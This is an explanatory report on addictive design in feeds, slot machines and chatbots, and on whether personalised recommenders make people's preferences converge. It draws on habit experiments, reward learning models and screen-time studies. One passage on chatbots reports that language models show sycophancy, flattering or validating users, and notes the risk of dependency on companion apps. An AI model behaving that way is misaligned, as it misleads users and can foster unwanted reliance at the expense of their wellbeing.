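# Addictive Design and the Convergence of Preferences under Personalised AI

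## What are the two worries, and what do their terms mean?

Addictive design means product features that prolong or repeat use beyond what users would choose on reflection. The term covers slot machines, endless social media feeds, and chatbots that adapt to each user. Much of the software behind such products predicts what each user will do next and uses the prediction to choose what to show or say. Some of these systems serve hundreds of millions of people, so a second worry, besides overuse, is that they could push whole populations toward the same preferences.

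The worry about addictive design, at its simplest, is that people act without deliberation, that is, without first weighing the reasons for and against an option. For example, someone opens a video app at nine in the evening to watch for ten minutes. Each clip starts as the last one ends, and nothing on the screen marks a place to stop. At half past eleven they put the phone down, annoyed, having never decided to watch for two and a half hours.

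Convergence is a fall in the differences between people's choices, opinions or preferences. It can happen even when people spend little time using an AI. Suppose a million people ask the same assistant what to watch on Friday. If most of them get the same few titles and most take the advice, their viewing will be much more alike than it would have been, though each person may have spent only two minutes on the question and enjoyed the film. If this happens every week, their tastes may start to converge too.

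### How a feed picks the next item

The software behind the video app is a recommender system: it picks and orders items for each user from predictions of that user's behaviour. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes four stages, following an account by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts the remainder, possibly millions of items, to about 500 that might interest this user. Ranking gives each of those a score, and re-ranking adjusts the order, for instance so that one creator does not fill the screen. A simplified scoring rule runs:

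Value = 1·P(like) + 3·P(comment) + 10·P(share) + 4·(expected viewing time) − 6·P(fake account) − 7·P(low-quality news) − 10·P(clickbait)

P(share) is the predicted probability that this user will share this item, and a share counts ten times as much as an equally likely "like". The negative terms lower the ranking of junk. No term represents whether the user will be glad the next day to have seen the item, though many platforms try to add one. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report that five of seven platforms at a workshop were already using surveys about individual items, which ask, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time.

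The positive terms in the rule all predict engagement, which is measured use of a product, such as clicks, viewing time, messages sent and return visits. Cunningham and colleagues use "engagement" only for actions on a single item and call return visits "retention". *Bridging Systems* (2023) points out that engagement is easy to record and often a decent guide to what people want, but that ranking by it also rewards people who make sensational or addictive material. Cunningham and colleagues note that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. This shows that ranking increased the time people spent, but not whether they wanted to spend that extra time.

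Personalisation means adapting what a system shows, says or chooses to data about one user. A language model writes by predicting each next word from the words so far, p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎). *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes a personalised model as one that also conditions on the user, p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎, Uᵢ). Without Uᵢ, everyone who asks about Friday's film gets the same default behaviour. With it, the answers can differ from person to person, though they may still all lean the same way.

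A habit is a learned response that a cue sets off even when the person no longer wants its result, as when someone reaches for their phone in a lift. Psychologists also distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. Someone can want to keep scrolling while getting little enjoyment from it. A feature that works through such cues and drives can bypass deliberation, meaning that it changes what someone does in a way that does not depend on their weighing of reasons.

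### From captology to chatbots

People were designing computers to change behaviour well before social media. Fogg (1997), in *Captology*, named the field using the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies". Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defined a computer as persuasive only when someone who makes, distributes or adopts it intends to change attitudes or behaviour. That person can be the user, such as someone who buys a calorie counter to eat less. By this definition, a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas doesn't persuade them, because nobody intended it to. Most of Fogg's examples were wholesome, such as a heart-rate monitor and a cartoon guide that praises children for eating vegetables. A short list of ethically doubtful ones included a computerised slot machine that uses animation and narration to make gambling more compelling.

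The intent test fits a calorie counter better than a modern feed, because engineers can set a ranking system to maximise viewing time without anyone intending that a particular person waste an evening.

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's 2012 book *Addiction by Design* examines slot machines and, according to Princeton University Press, draws on fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas. MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction* opens with Mollie, a hotel worker who told Schüll that she played to stay in "that machine zone where nothing else matters", not to win. Newer machines suited such players because they paid out frequent small wins instead of rare jackpots; one gambler found a big win irritating because it interrupted the flow. Gambling disorder affects perhaps 1 to 2% of Americans, yet that group can account for 30 to 60% of machine-gambling revenue. The designers Schüll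 met talked about raising profits, and none described their aim as addicting people. So a product can be compulsive even if no designer intends it, and the harm can be concentrated in a small minority, where an average over all users would hide it.

*Hooked* (Eyal and Hoover, 2014) is a manual for software companies on how to get people to return to a product unprompted. Nir Eyal set out to learn how products do this after helping to start a firm that placed advertisements in online social games. The book describes a loop of trigger, action, variable reward and investment. Slot machines and lotteries are the classic cases of variable reward. Eyal defended the method, arguing that habit-forming products should help people do what they already want to do and make choices that are better by their own standards. This is nearly the opposite of how addictive design is defined. Defenders and critics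 therefore both judge products by what the user would endorse on reflection, but disagree about how often products meet that standard.

Meanwhile, platforms changed the measures they used to rank feeds. *Agentic AI* (2026) says that early recommenders aimed mainly for relevance, suggesting items similar to those a user had searched for or used before. Around 2012, YouTube switched from counting clicks to counting watch time. One explanation is that clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails, while watch time showed that people found a video worth finishing. Another is that longer sessions sell more advertising. Both can be true. Researchers still dispute whether watch time tracks satisfaction or only absorption. Instagram and Twitter began ranking by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit did so in 2021.

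Fogg wrote in 1998 that people respond to computers as tools, as media and as social actors, an idea that chatbots make relevant again. A feed is mostly a medium, but a chatbot is more like a social actor because it takes turns, remembers and praises. Kirk and colleagues record that by 2024 ChatGPT could store details from past conversations, and Replika and Character.AI sold companions with customised personas. They list dependency among the risks and note that language models already show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user. As early as 1997, Fogg and Clifford Nass published a paper on computers that flatter, "Silicon Sycophants".

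### Seeing, choosing and wanting

A claim that people are becoming more alike can refer to what they see, what they choose or what they want. Researchers measure these differently, and evidence about one does not show whether the others are converging.

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, found that strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed less in the news Google showed them than in the news they chose to visit. During the American elections of 2018 and 2020, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the search results they saw. The researchers also collected the results they followed and the sites they visited overall. Each news site had a partisanship score from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). In 2018, the gap between the average strong Republican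 and the average strong Democrat was 0.062 in the results they saw, 0.106 in the results they followed and 0.206 in their overall browsing. The gaps in 2020 were smaller but followed the same order, at 0.037, 0.096 and 0.134. Someone who looked only at the result pages would have concluded that partisans read much the same news. The finding may not carry over to feeds, which show content without the user typing a query.

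People can also choose things they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. A kind host takes this as proof of enjoyment and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. The paper's mathematical model splits the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next; otherwise, the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. If p were zero, longer sessions would mean happier users. When p is above zero, a longer session may only mean that the user made more of the decisions on impulse. The platform in the model aims only to improve its users' welfare, but it can still fail because it infers what they want from what they do.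 The model proves that this error is possible, but measurement is needed to find out how common it is.

"Want" has a further ambiguity. Brown, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, distinguishes spontaneous desires from the desires people want to have. The person on the sofa wants the next clip but also wants not to want it. Answers to a survey question such as "do you want to see more like this?" may reflect either kind of desire.

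### Narrower is different from more alike

Two simple measures keep the effects on one person apart from the effects on a population. Suppose a person divides viewing among several genres, with share p in each. Breadth, how varied one person's own choices are, is the entropy of those shares:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The unit is the bit, and a genre with a zero share adds nothing. With four genres H runs from 0, when one genre takes everything, to 2, when all four get equal time. For two people with shares p and q, the difference between them is

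D = ½ Σ |p − q|

which is the fraction of one person's viewing that would have to move to another genre to match the other's. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Averaging D between one person and everybody else gives that person's distinctiveness.

Viewer A's shares are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and viewer B's are the reverse. A's breadth is 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332, or about 1.85 bits, and B's is the same. The gaps between their shares are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8, so D is 0.4. Three things might then happen to the two viewers.

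| | A's shares | B's shares | Breadth of each | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.85 bits | 0.4 |
| Each gets only a favourite | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 bits | 1 |
| Both move to one hit genre | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 bits | 0 |
| Both sample everything equally | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 2 bits | 0 |

A feed that serves only favourites narrows both viewers' tastes as far as possible and moves them as far apart as possible. A feed that serves both viewers a shared hit narrows their tastes somewhat and makes them identical. In the last row, their tastes become both broader and identical. Polarisation can only occur between groups. If many people who roughly resemble viewer A end up with the first genre, and many who roughly resemble viewer B end up with the fourth, members of each group become more alike while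 the groups move apart. The average of D over the whole population could barely change as this happens.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, place genres along a line, measure a user's breadth as the variance of what they consume, and compare users by their average position. Unlike D, this approach accounts for a thriller being closer to a crime drama than to an opera. But comparing averages makes two users look identical when one watches only the middle of the line and the other divides their viewing equally between the two ends. In the paper's simulation, recommenders that learned from past consumption drew users toward the same blockbusters and left each user's breadth roughly unchanged.

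Each simulated user there has one fixed taste, so choices converged while wants, by construction, did not change. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, instead recompute each user's scores for items from accumulated behaviour as the simulation runs. They start from reports in some earlier studies that recommenders widen what individuals consume while reducing variety across the population. Using Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, they found that heavier reliance on recommendations could make individuals' consumption look broader at the end of a run, but that at any fixed level of reliance individual breadth fell over time. A single snapshot can therefore mislead even about breadth. Since one simulation fixes tastes and the other lets them change with consumption, neither can show whether real people's wants follow their viewing.

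### Where the worries meet

The two worries overlap most directly in an induced preference shift, which is a change in what a user wants caused by the system serving that user. Barlacchi and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could produce one. Users' choices become training data, the retrained system makes new recommendations, and those influence the next choices. A system that scores well by keeping people watching can do so by fitting their tastes or by shifting those tastes toward whatever holds attention most reliably. If it shifts their tastes without their weighing any reasons, and the same few kinds of clip hold nearly everyone's attention, the same process bypasses deliberation and makes preferences converge.

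The training data might also link the two worries. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), clicks and views over-represent quick, emotional reactions, so a system that learns from them learns more about impulses than about considered tastes. If impulses vary less from person to person than considered tastes do, catering to them would make people more alike as well as less deliberate. This is a conjecture, and impulses might vary just as much, with one person unable to resist chess and another unable to resist house renovations.

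In that case addictive design would be widespread but preferences would not converge, since each person would lose the evening to something different, as in the second row of the table. Convergence can also occur without addictive design. A million people might read an assistant's reasons for watching a film, think them over, agree, watch it once and go to bed on time. A daily limit on screen time would have prevented the evening lost to the video feed, but it would leave those million people's film choices just as alike.

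## How do products build habits that run without deliberation?

People usually have a reason for opening a video app the first few times, such as a friend's recommendation or a dull train journey. Months later, they may find the app already open in a supermarket queue, with no memory of deciding to open it. Psychologists explain this change as learning by repetition. At first, a situation (the queue) prompts a response (tapping the icon), which brings a reward (a funny clip). Each repetition in similar circumstances strengthens the link in memory between the situation and the response. When the link is strong enough, the queue alone triggers the tap, whether or not the person still wants a clip.

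Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, list cues that can set off social media use: the sofa where someone usually posts, the time of day, boredom, the sight of the phone, and the app's icon, layout and notifications. The company designs only the last three, and the rest come from the user's daily life. Habit can also drive just part of an activity. Writing a post takes thought, but opening the app and tapping the text box may not, so a user can start a session out of habit and then partly steer it by deliberation.

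### Telling a habit from a choice

People can do something often without it being a habit. A person who checks the forecast every morning may want to know, each time, whether to take a coat. To distinguish habits from deliberate actions, experimenters use outcome devaluation. They train an animal to work for a reward, make the reward unattractive, and see whether the animal keeps working.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. They were then tested on two days, after 45 minutes in which they could drink the lever's flavour on one day and a different flavour on the other. The lever delivered nothing during the tests, so the mice could not learn anything new from pressing it. Mice with only brief training pressed less after filling up on the lever's flavour than after the other one, which means they had been pressing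 to get it. Experimenters call the pressing a habit if an animal presses just as much on both days. A rough equivalent for a phone would be to fill someone's feed with clips they have already seen and count how often they still open it.

In theory, the more people practise a response, the less it should matter to them when the reward loses its value. This has been surprisingly hard to show. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Volunteers with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days of training kept pressing. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that all failed to produce habits through extra practice. Two later attempts to repeat the snack result also failed.

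Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many apparent habits in these experiments were ordinary choices, because a volunteer who is full may keep pressing to earn a snack for later. To avoid this, they tested 107 students with money instead and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Students trained for three days cut back on the losing key about as much as those trained for one. Those who adjusted least also tended to rate the losing outcome as more attractive, so some of them may have misunderstood the instructions.

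Habits show up more clearly when people have little time to think. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained volunteers for six days, over 1,440 trials, to answer pictures of four buildings with one of two responses. On the seventh day, they swapped the correct response for two of the buildings. Volunteers had to answer when a tone sounded, and the experimenters varied how long the picture was on screen before the tone. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, the 28 volunteers were right about 89% of the time for unchanged buildings but only 64% of the time for swapped ones. The old response became 19 percentage points less common with 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and 27 points less common with 0.8 to 1.1 seconds. In a parallel experiment that devalued a reward instead of swapping responses, 29 other volunteers made no fewer unwanted responses when they had more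 time, although a measure that corrected for their general slowness to respond improved slightly.

So people can often override a well-practised response if they have a moment to think and a reason to do so. Pressing buttons in a laboratory is very different from using a phone at home, but if phone habits work similarly, a product does not need to create an irresistible habit. It may be enough that each step is quick and nothing prompts the user to reconsider.

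### Why unpredictable rewards stay interesting

A simple equation describes how someone learns what to expect from opening an app:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the reward the person expects, r is the reward they get, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each outcome moves the expectation. r − V is the prediction error, or surprise. Suppose the app gives a reward of 1 every time, V starts at 0, and α is 0.2.

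| Opening | Expected reward, V | Actual reward, r | Surprise, r − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5th | 0.59 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 10th | 0.87 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 20th | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |

By the twentieth opening the person knows what is coming, and there is almost nothing left to learn.

Now suppose the app gives a reward of 4 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The average reward is still 1, so V also settles around 1, moving a little with each outcome. But no outcome matches it. A win gives a surprise of 4 − 1 = +3, and a blank gives a surprise of 0 − 1 = −1. These average to zero (¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0), so V stops climbing. The average size of the surprise, however, is 1.5, and it stays there however many times the person checks.

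Slot machines and lotteries use the same variable rewards, which help explain why people keep checking after the rewards stop. If a reward has always come, a single miss shows that something has changed. If it comes a quarter of the time, ten misses in a row will happen by chance about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so a person can reasonably keep trying for quite a while.

None of this proves that variable rewards cause compulsion. The equation describes what people expect, and V is about 1 in both cases, so someone who acted on V alone would find the two apps equally attractive. The equation also has no term for lost sleep or for a wish to stop. Birdwatchers get variable rewards too, and most of them can stop when they want to. Linking surprise to compulsion requires evidence that unpredictability makes a cue more attractive than its average reward would justify.

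Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that a cue attracts rats more strongly when a reward follows it half the time than when a reward follows it every time. Uncertain rewards also made rats respond more strongly to amphetamine afterwards. Robinson and Berridge think this may be especially relevant to gambling. It is an open question whether the much smaller and more frequent uncertainties of a feed have a similar effect.

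### Wanting can outlast liking

Robinson and Berridge's own theory, first published in 1993, rests on the difference between wanting and liking. Like most of their colleagues, they first believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Then Berridge and others destroyed nearly all the dopamine in certain brain regions of rats. The rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any reward. But when the experimenters put something sweet in the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do. They still liked sugar but had lost the drive to get it. People with Parkinson's disease, who also lack dopamine, give chocolate milkshakes normal ratings.

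According to the theory, repeated drug use can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system overreact to anything associated with the drug. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or declines. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. People can also want a drug without noticing it. In one experiment, cocaine users chose between a button that gave a very weak dose of cocaine and one that gave salt water. They kept pressing the cocaine button even though they insisted that both were worthless.

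Wanting in this sense differs from habit, though both can keep people doing something they no longer enjoy. Robinson and Berridge retell a story from the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a good way to avoid a cigarette when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking one. Guthrie had finished the apple and lit a cigarette without noticing, because the one action triggered the other. A craving, by contrast, seizes attention. Robinson and Berridge argue that habit alone cannot explain addiction, because people who need a drug constantly find new ways to pay for it and new places to buy it, which they can't do without thinking. Similarly, someone who opens an app absent-mindedly in a lift is probably showing a habit, while someone who deletes the app, misses it and reinstalls it at midnight is showing something closer to wanting.

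Robinson and Berridge developed the theory to explain drug addiction. They now extend it to some people with compulsive gambling, binge eating or compulsive sexual behaviour, whose brains respond unusually strongly to the relevant cues. They also report that up to 45% of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which in some cases lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. These cases are good evidence that dopamine can drive compulsive behaviour in people who take no recreational drugs, but medication, rather than a feed, stimulated these patients' dopamine receptors.

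### What each feature does

*TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a medical review, describes how the app opens for a new user on a full-screen video that is already playing. The average clip lasts about 30 seconds, swiping up brings the next one, and the stream has no end. At that length, the two and a half hours lost in the earlier example come to about 300 clips.

Infinite scroll removes stopping points. Readers had to do something to carry on when they reached the last page of a newspaper or the "next" button on an older website. Autoplay goes further by making continuing the default, so that only stopping takes action. Viewers can leave after any clip but never have to decide whether to stay. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which people reported 21% less distraction when researchers switched off a set of attention-capturing features that included infinite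 scroll. Because the researchers switched the features off together, the figure doesn't show how much of the change came from removing infinite scroll.

Cues such as boredom or a supermarket queue arise by chance, but a notification can supply one by interrupting a conversation or a night's sleep. Checking it is often a small gamble, since the buzz could mean a message from a friend or an advertisement for shoes.

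A streak counts consecutive days of use and resets to zero after a missed day, so users lose something by stopping. On day 3 they have little to lose, but by day 200 they may open the app just to protect the number, even when they have no interest in using it. Streaks differ from the other features because the user may still be deliberating, and the product has given them a new reason to return. The daily visits also provide the repetition that habits need.

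Personalised ranking raises the reward. In the example above, suppose better predictions increase the share of clips worth 4 from a quarter to a half. The expected reward doubles from 1 to 2. The surprises become +2 and −2, so their average size also rises, from 1.5 to 2. But if nine clips in ten are good, the expected reward is 3.6 while the average surprise drops to 0.72. A very accurate feed would therefore be more rewarding but less like a slot machine. We can't tell from the equation which of these matters more to viewers, which is a reason to be careful when comparing feeds to gambling. Products can also use this kind of prediction to time the cue, by sending a notification at an hour when a particular user tends to respond.

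### Evidence from people who post

The best field evidence about rewards and habits concerns posting, because each post has a time stamp and a count of likes. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander et al., 2021) analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. The paper applied a model of how fast rats press levers to how often people post. The model assumes that each person keeps a running estimate of the likes they are earning, less the effort of posting, and adjusts it when the result differs from what they expected. When likes are plentiful, waiting means missing more of them, so the person should post again sooner.

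On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a user's estimated rate of reward was high. On the three forums, it was 8%, 16% and 18% shorter. The learning model fitted about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a fixed pace regardless of likes.

Such data can mislead, since someone on a good holiday might both post more and get more likes for better pictures. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. The experimenters set the number of likes, which appeared to come from other participants, at 0 to 9 per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they received fewer likes. So likes affect how quickly people post, but only modestly. The researchers say their data do not show whether heavy use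 is addictive.

Anderson and Wood argued that likes matter mainly before a habit has formed. When they reanalysed the Instagram data, they found that likes sped up the next post mainly among people who posted infrequently. They then followed 121 Facebook users for a week, with assistants checking for new reactions about every 15 minutes. Participants had rated how far they posted "automatically" or "without thinking". Those with weak posting habits posted again sooner after a well-received post, but reactions did not affect how soon those with strong habits posted again.

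The habitual posters said they cared about feedback at least as much as others did, and they wrongly predicted that a good reception would make them post more. This is close to a real-life devaluation test, but the reward only varied in size and never became unwelcome.

Changing the cues should disrupt a habit even if the change makes the activity more rewarding. Anderson and Wood tested this using Facebook's redesign in April 2007, which made friends' posts more prominent and invited users to say what they were doing. Among 5,319 users, the typical gap between posts shrank by about 10% for people who had posted once a week and grew by about 40% for people who had posted daily. The daily posters returned to their old pace in the following months, presumably as they got used to the new layout. In an earlier study, Anderson and Wood (2021) found a similar pattern after a 2008 redesign, which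 slowed down only frequent posters.

The pattern is consistent, but the statistical effects are small and some checks failed. In the Facebook study, the result disappeared when the researchers measured habit by past frequency and reward by comments. Frequent posters might also have had motives that nobody measured. This evidence concerns posting, but most of an evening on a video app is spent scrolling, which takes far less effort. *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, a dissertation on Twitter/X, does examine scrolling and also attributes frequent use of it to habit.

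### Interrupting the scroll

Studies of short video restore a stopping point and observe what people do. Meinhardt and colleagues had 104 people install an app for a week that detected continuous scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes of scrolling, the app randomly showed a pop-up suggesting a break, made the video gradually harder to see, or made the phone vibrate more and more. The last two effects built up over about three and a half minutes.

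People stopped soonest after the pop-up, but those who scrolled past it soon rated it lower, while ratings of the dimming picture held up longest. Impulsive participants gained the most from the pop-up, and the type of interruption made little difference for people with low impulsivity. These results would fit the idea that the feed works mainly by removing the moment of decision, since a plain question restores that moment and most helps the people least likely to pause on their own. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment compared the interruptions with each other and not with uninterrupted scrolling.

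*Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), an earlier experiment with 72 people, also used a reminder after 15 minutes. Sleepy participants were more willing to accept the reminder but less likely to act on it, which is hard to explain if each swipe reflects a fresh decision.

Usage records fit the idea of cues scattered through the day. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) examined viewing histories donated by 107 TikTok users. They found that people whose questionnaire answers suggested addiction returned in more separate sessions, though usage data alone identified them poorly.

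### Dopamine, effort and people's own goals

The popular explanation for all this, that each like delivers a pleasurable "dopamine hit", goes beyond the science. Dopamine has much more to do with wanting than with pleasure, as suggested by the rats that licked their lips without it. Addiction researchers still dispute whether the dopamine system in addicted people is underactive or overreactive. Lindström and colleagues drew on theories about dopamine for their model, but they measured only behaviour, which they note cannot reveal what happened in anyone's brain. Likes do activate the brain's reward circuits, but so do food and money, so a brain scan alone cannot show that likes resemble drugs more than they resemble food. Despite claims that fast digital rewards dull the enjoyment of slower ones, researchers have yet to establish whether problematic social media use is associated with a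 loss of pleasure, according to the 2026 review *Not Feeling It*.

The argument that products build habits is based on what people do, so it doesn't depend on the dopamine story. A better objection is that habits are useful. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that they let people act quickly and with little mental effort in stable situations. Someone who checks the family group chat every morning without thinking may be acting from habit and still doing what they would choose if they thought about it.

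According to Inderscience's *Online, all the time?* (2026), a publisher's summary of a survey of 384 people, psychological and social needs may explain social media use better than habit or addiction does. This is plausible for many users, but a survey of motives is weak evidence against habit, because people can have good reasons for using an app and still usually open it without thinking about them. Anderson and Wood's habitual posters also reported strong social motives, but their posting didn't change when those motives were satisfied or frustrated.

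## How much heavy use goes against people's own wishes?

Time spent on an app can't show how much of that time was unwanted. Two people might each watch videos for two hours a day, but one would choose two hours again tomorrow and the other only thirty minutes. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in *Digital addiction* that some features that increase use make people want to allow themselves more of a product in future, while others make them want to restrict it.

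Economists therefore compare what people do in the moment with what they choose in advance, before the temptation arises. The easiest method is to ask people what they want, but they may not act on what they say. In *Social media and functional deterioration*, a survey of 526 university students, 89% said they wanted to spend less time on social media. A stricter test is to offer people a commitment device, a tool that restricts their own later choices, such as a daily limit that blocks an app. People who expect to stick to their plans have no reason to use one, let alone pay for it. Researchers can also offer people money to stop using an app, and the amount people demand shows how much they value it.

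### Plans that fail on the night

Suppose an evening's scrolling gives someone 10 units of enjoyment now and 12 units of tiredness tomorrow. This person has present bias, an extra pull toward whatever is immediate, and counts anything delayed at 0.7 of its full value. In the moment, the enjoyment counts as 10 and the tiredness as 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so the person scrolls. The day before, both are in the future, so the enjoyment counts as 7 and the tiredness as 8.4, and the person would prefer not to scroll.

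Ordinary impatience doesn't produce this reversal. If the person discounted by 0.7 for every day of delay, then a day ahead the enjoyment would count as 7 and the harm, now two days off, as 12 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 5.88. The person would plan to scroll and then do so. Present bias of this size also causes a reversal only when the harm is between 10 and about 14.3 (10 ÷ 0.7). Below that range the person wants to scroll even in advance, and above it they resist even in the moment. It therefore explains modest harms, such as lost sleep, better than severe ones, such as losing a house.

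A day ahead, the person would give up as much as 1.4 units (8.4 − 7) for a lock on the app if they foresee the problem. Someone who wrongly expects to resist sees no need for a lock, so demand for commitment devices can understate unwanted use.

### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the main experiment on this question, run in 2020. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, an average of 153 minutes a day in total. The researchers count all of this as social media use, although some web browsing isn't.

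For three weeks, a randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. They cut 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This persistence is a sign of habit formation (use today raises use later), but it doesn't show that the use was unwanted, because people can welcome a habit.

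In the experiment's other treatment, another random group could set daily limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, so people had to choose in advance. Although nobody paid them to do it, 89% set a limit tight enough to bind at some point, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, though 42% would give up nothing. Obeying their limits would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day, but most could extend a limit immediately or after a short wait, and many did. About half the time they saved went to other apps.

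The better-known estimate, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, comes from a model that combines the two treatments. It assumes that the limits removed all temptation while they were in force, so the first three weeks' reduction, 24.3 minutes a day, measures temptation's immediate effect. Habit then enlarges it. In the model, an extra minute a day in one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and about 0.49 in all. Those added minutes feed later habits too, so the long-run effect is

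24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31% of 153. About half of the headline figure is therefore an extrapolation from the habit model. That model also implies that the limits should have cut use by more and more as old habits faded, whereas the effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that motivation may have worn off. On the other hand, most of their alternative assumptions gave estimates above 31%. The limits might also have worked less well if the surveys had not walked people through setting them.

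The amount of unwanted use varies widely around the average. In the 2026 update, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, more than 60 minutes for 32%, and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so about a third of users account for at least half of all unwanted time. The researchers inferred this spread from how tight people made their limits, so their estimates probably miss some people who don't notice they have a problem.

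The loss from unwanted use may be small. In the model, it is about $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants gave up for the tool. Across all American users, this comes to about $20 billion a year. Allcott and colleagues compare that with estimates that individual platforms give their American users from $50 billion to over $300 billion of value a year. Someone can use a product more than they would like and still be much better off with it than without it.

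### Staying because everyone else does

That last comparison assumes that a person who quits a platform does so while everyone else stays. A screen-time limit helps someone who plans to use an app less but gives in at the moment. It doesn't help a student who would gladly leave TikTok if her friends left too.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this second kind of unwanted use among American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users to put a value on going four weeks without the platform under different conditions. The students knew the researchers might carry out their choices.

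| What happens for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers have asked all other participating students to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the last case, 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would pay to have the platform removed for everyone, including themselves. If a world without TikTok has a value of zero, using it alongside everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user. That user would need $55 to quit while everyone else stays, so being the only person without it must be worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. Staying is therefore better than quitting alone, but both are worse than a world without TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market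 trap, and it can affect people with perfect self-control. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students' most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, though some also mentioned entertainment, information and addiction.

When other students valued map apps by the same method, they wanted to keep them, even if everyone would lose them together. This suggests that the negative answers didn't simply come from the procedure or from anger at technology companies. The selection of participants is a more serious problem. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The true share is probably lower than among the participants, though still large.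 The Instagram participants also put the chance of a mass shutdown at only about 45%, which may have made their answers less careful, but those who thought a shutdown more likely valued the platform even more negatively.

### Small changes in mood

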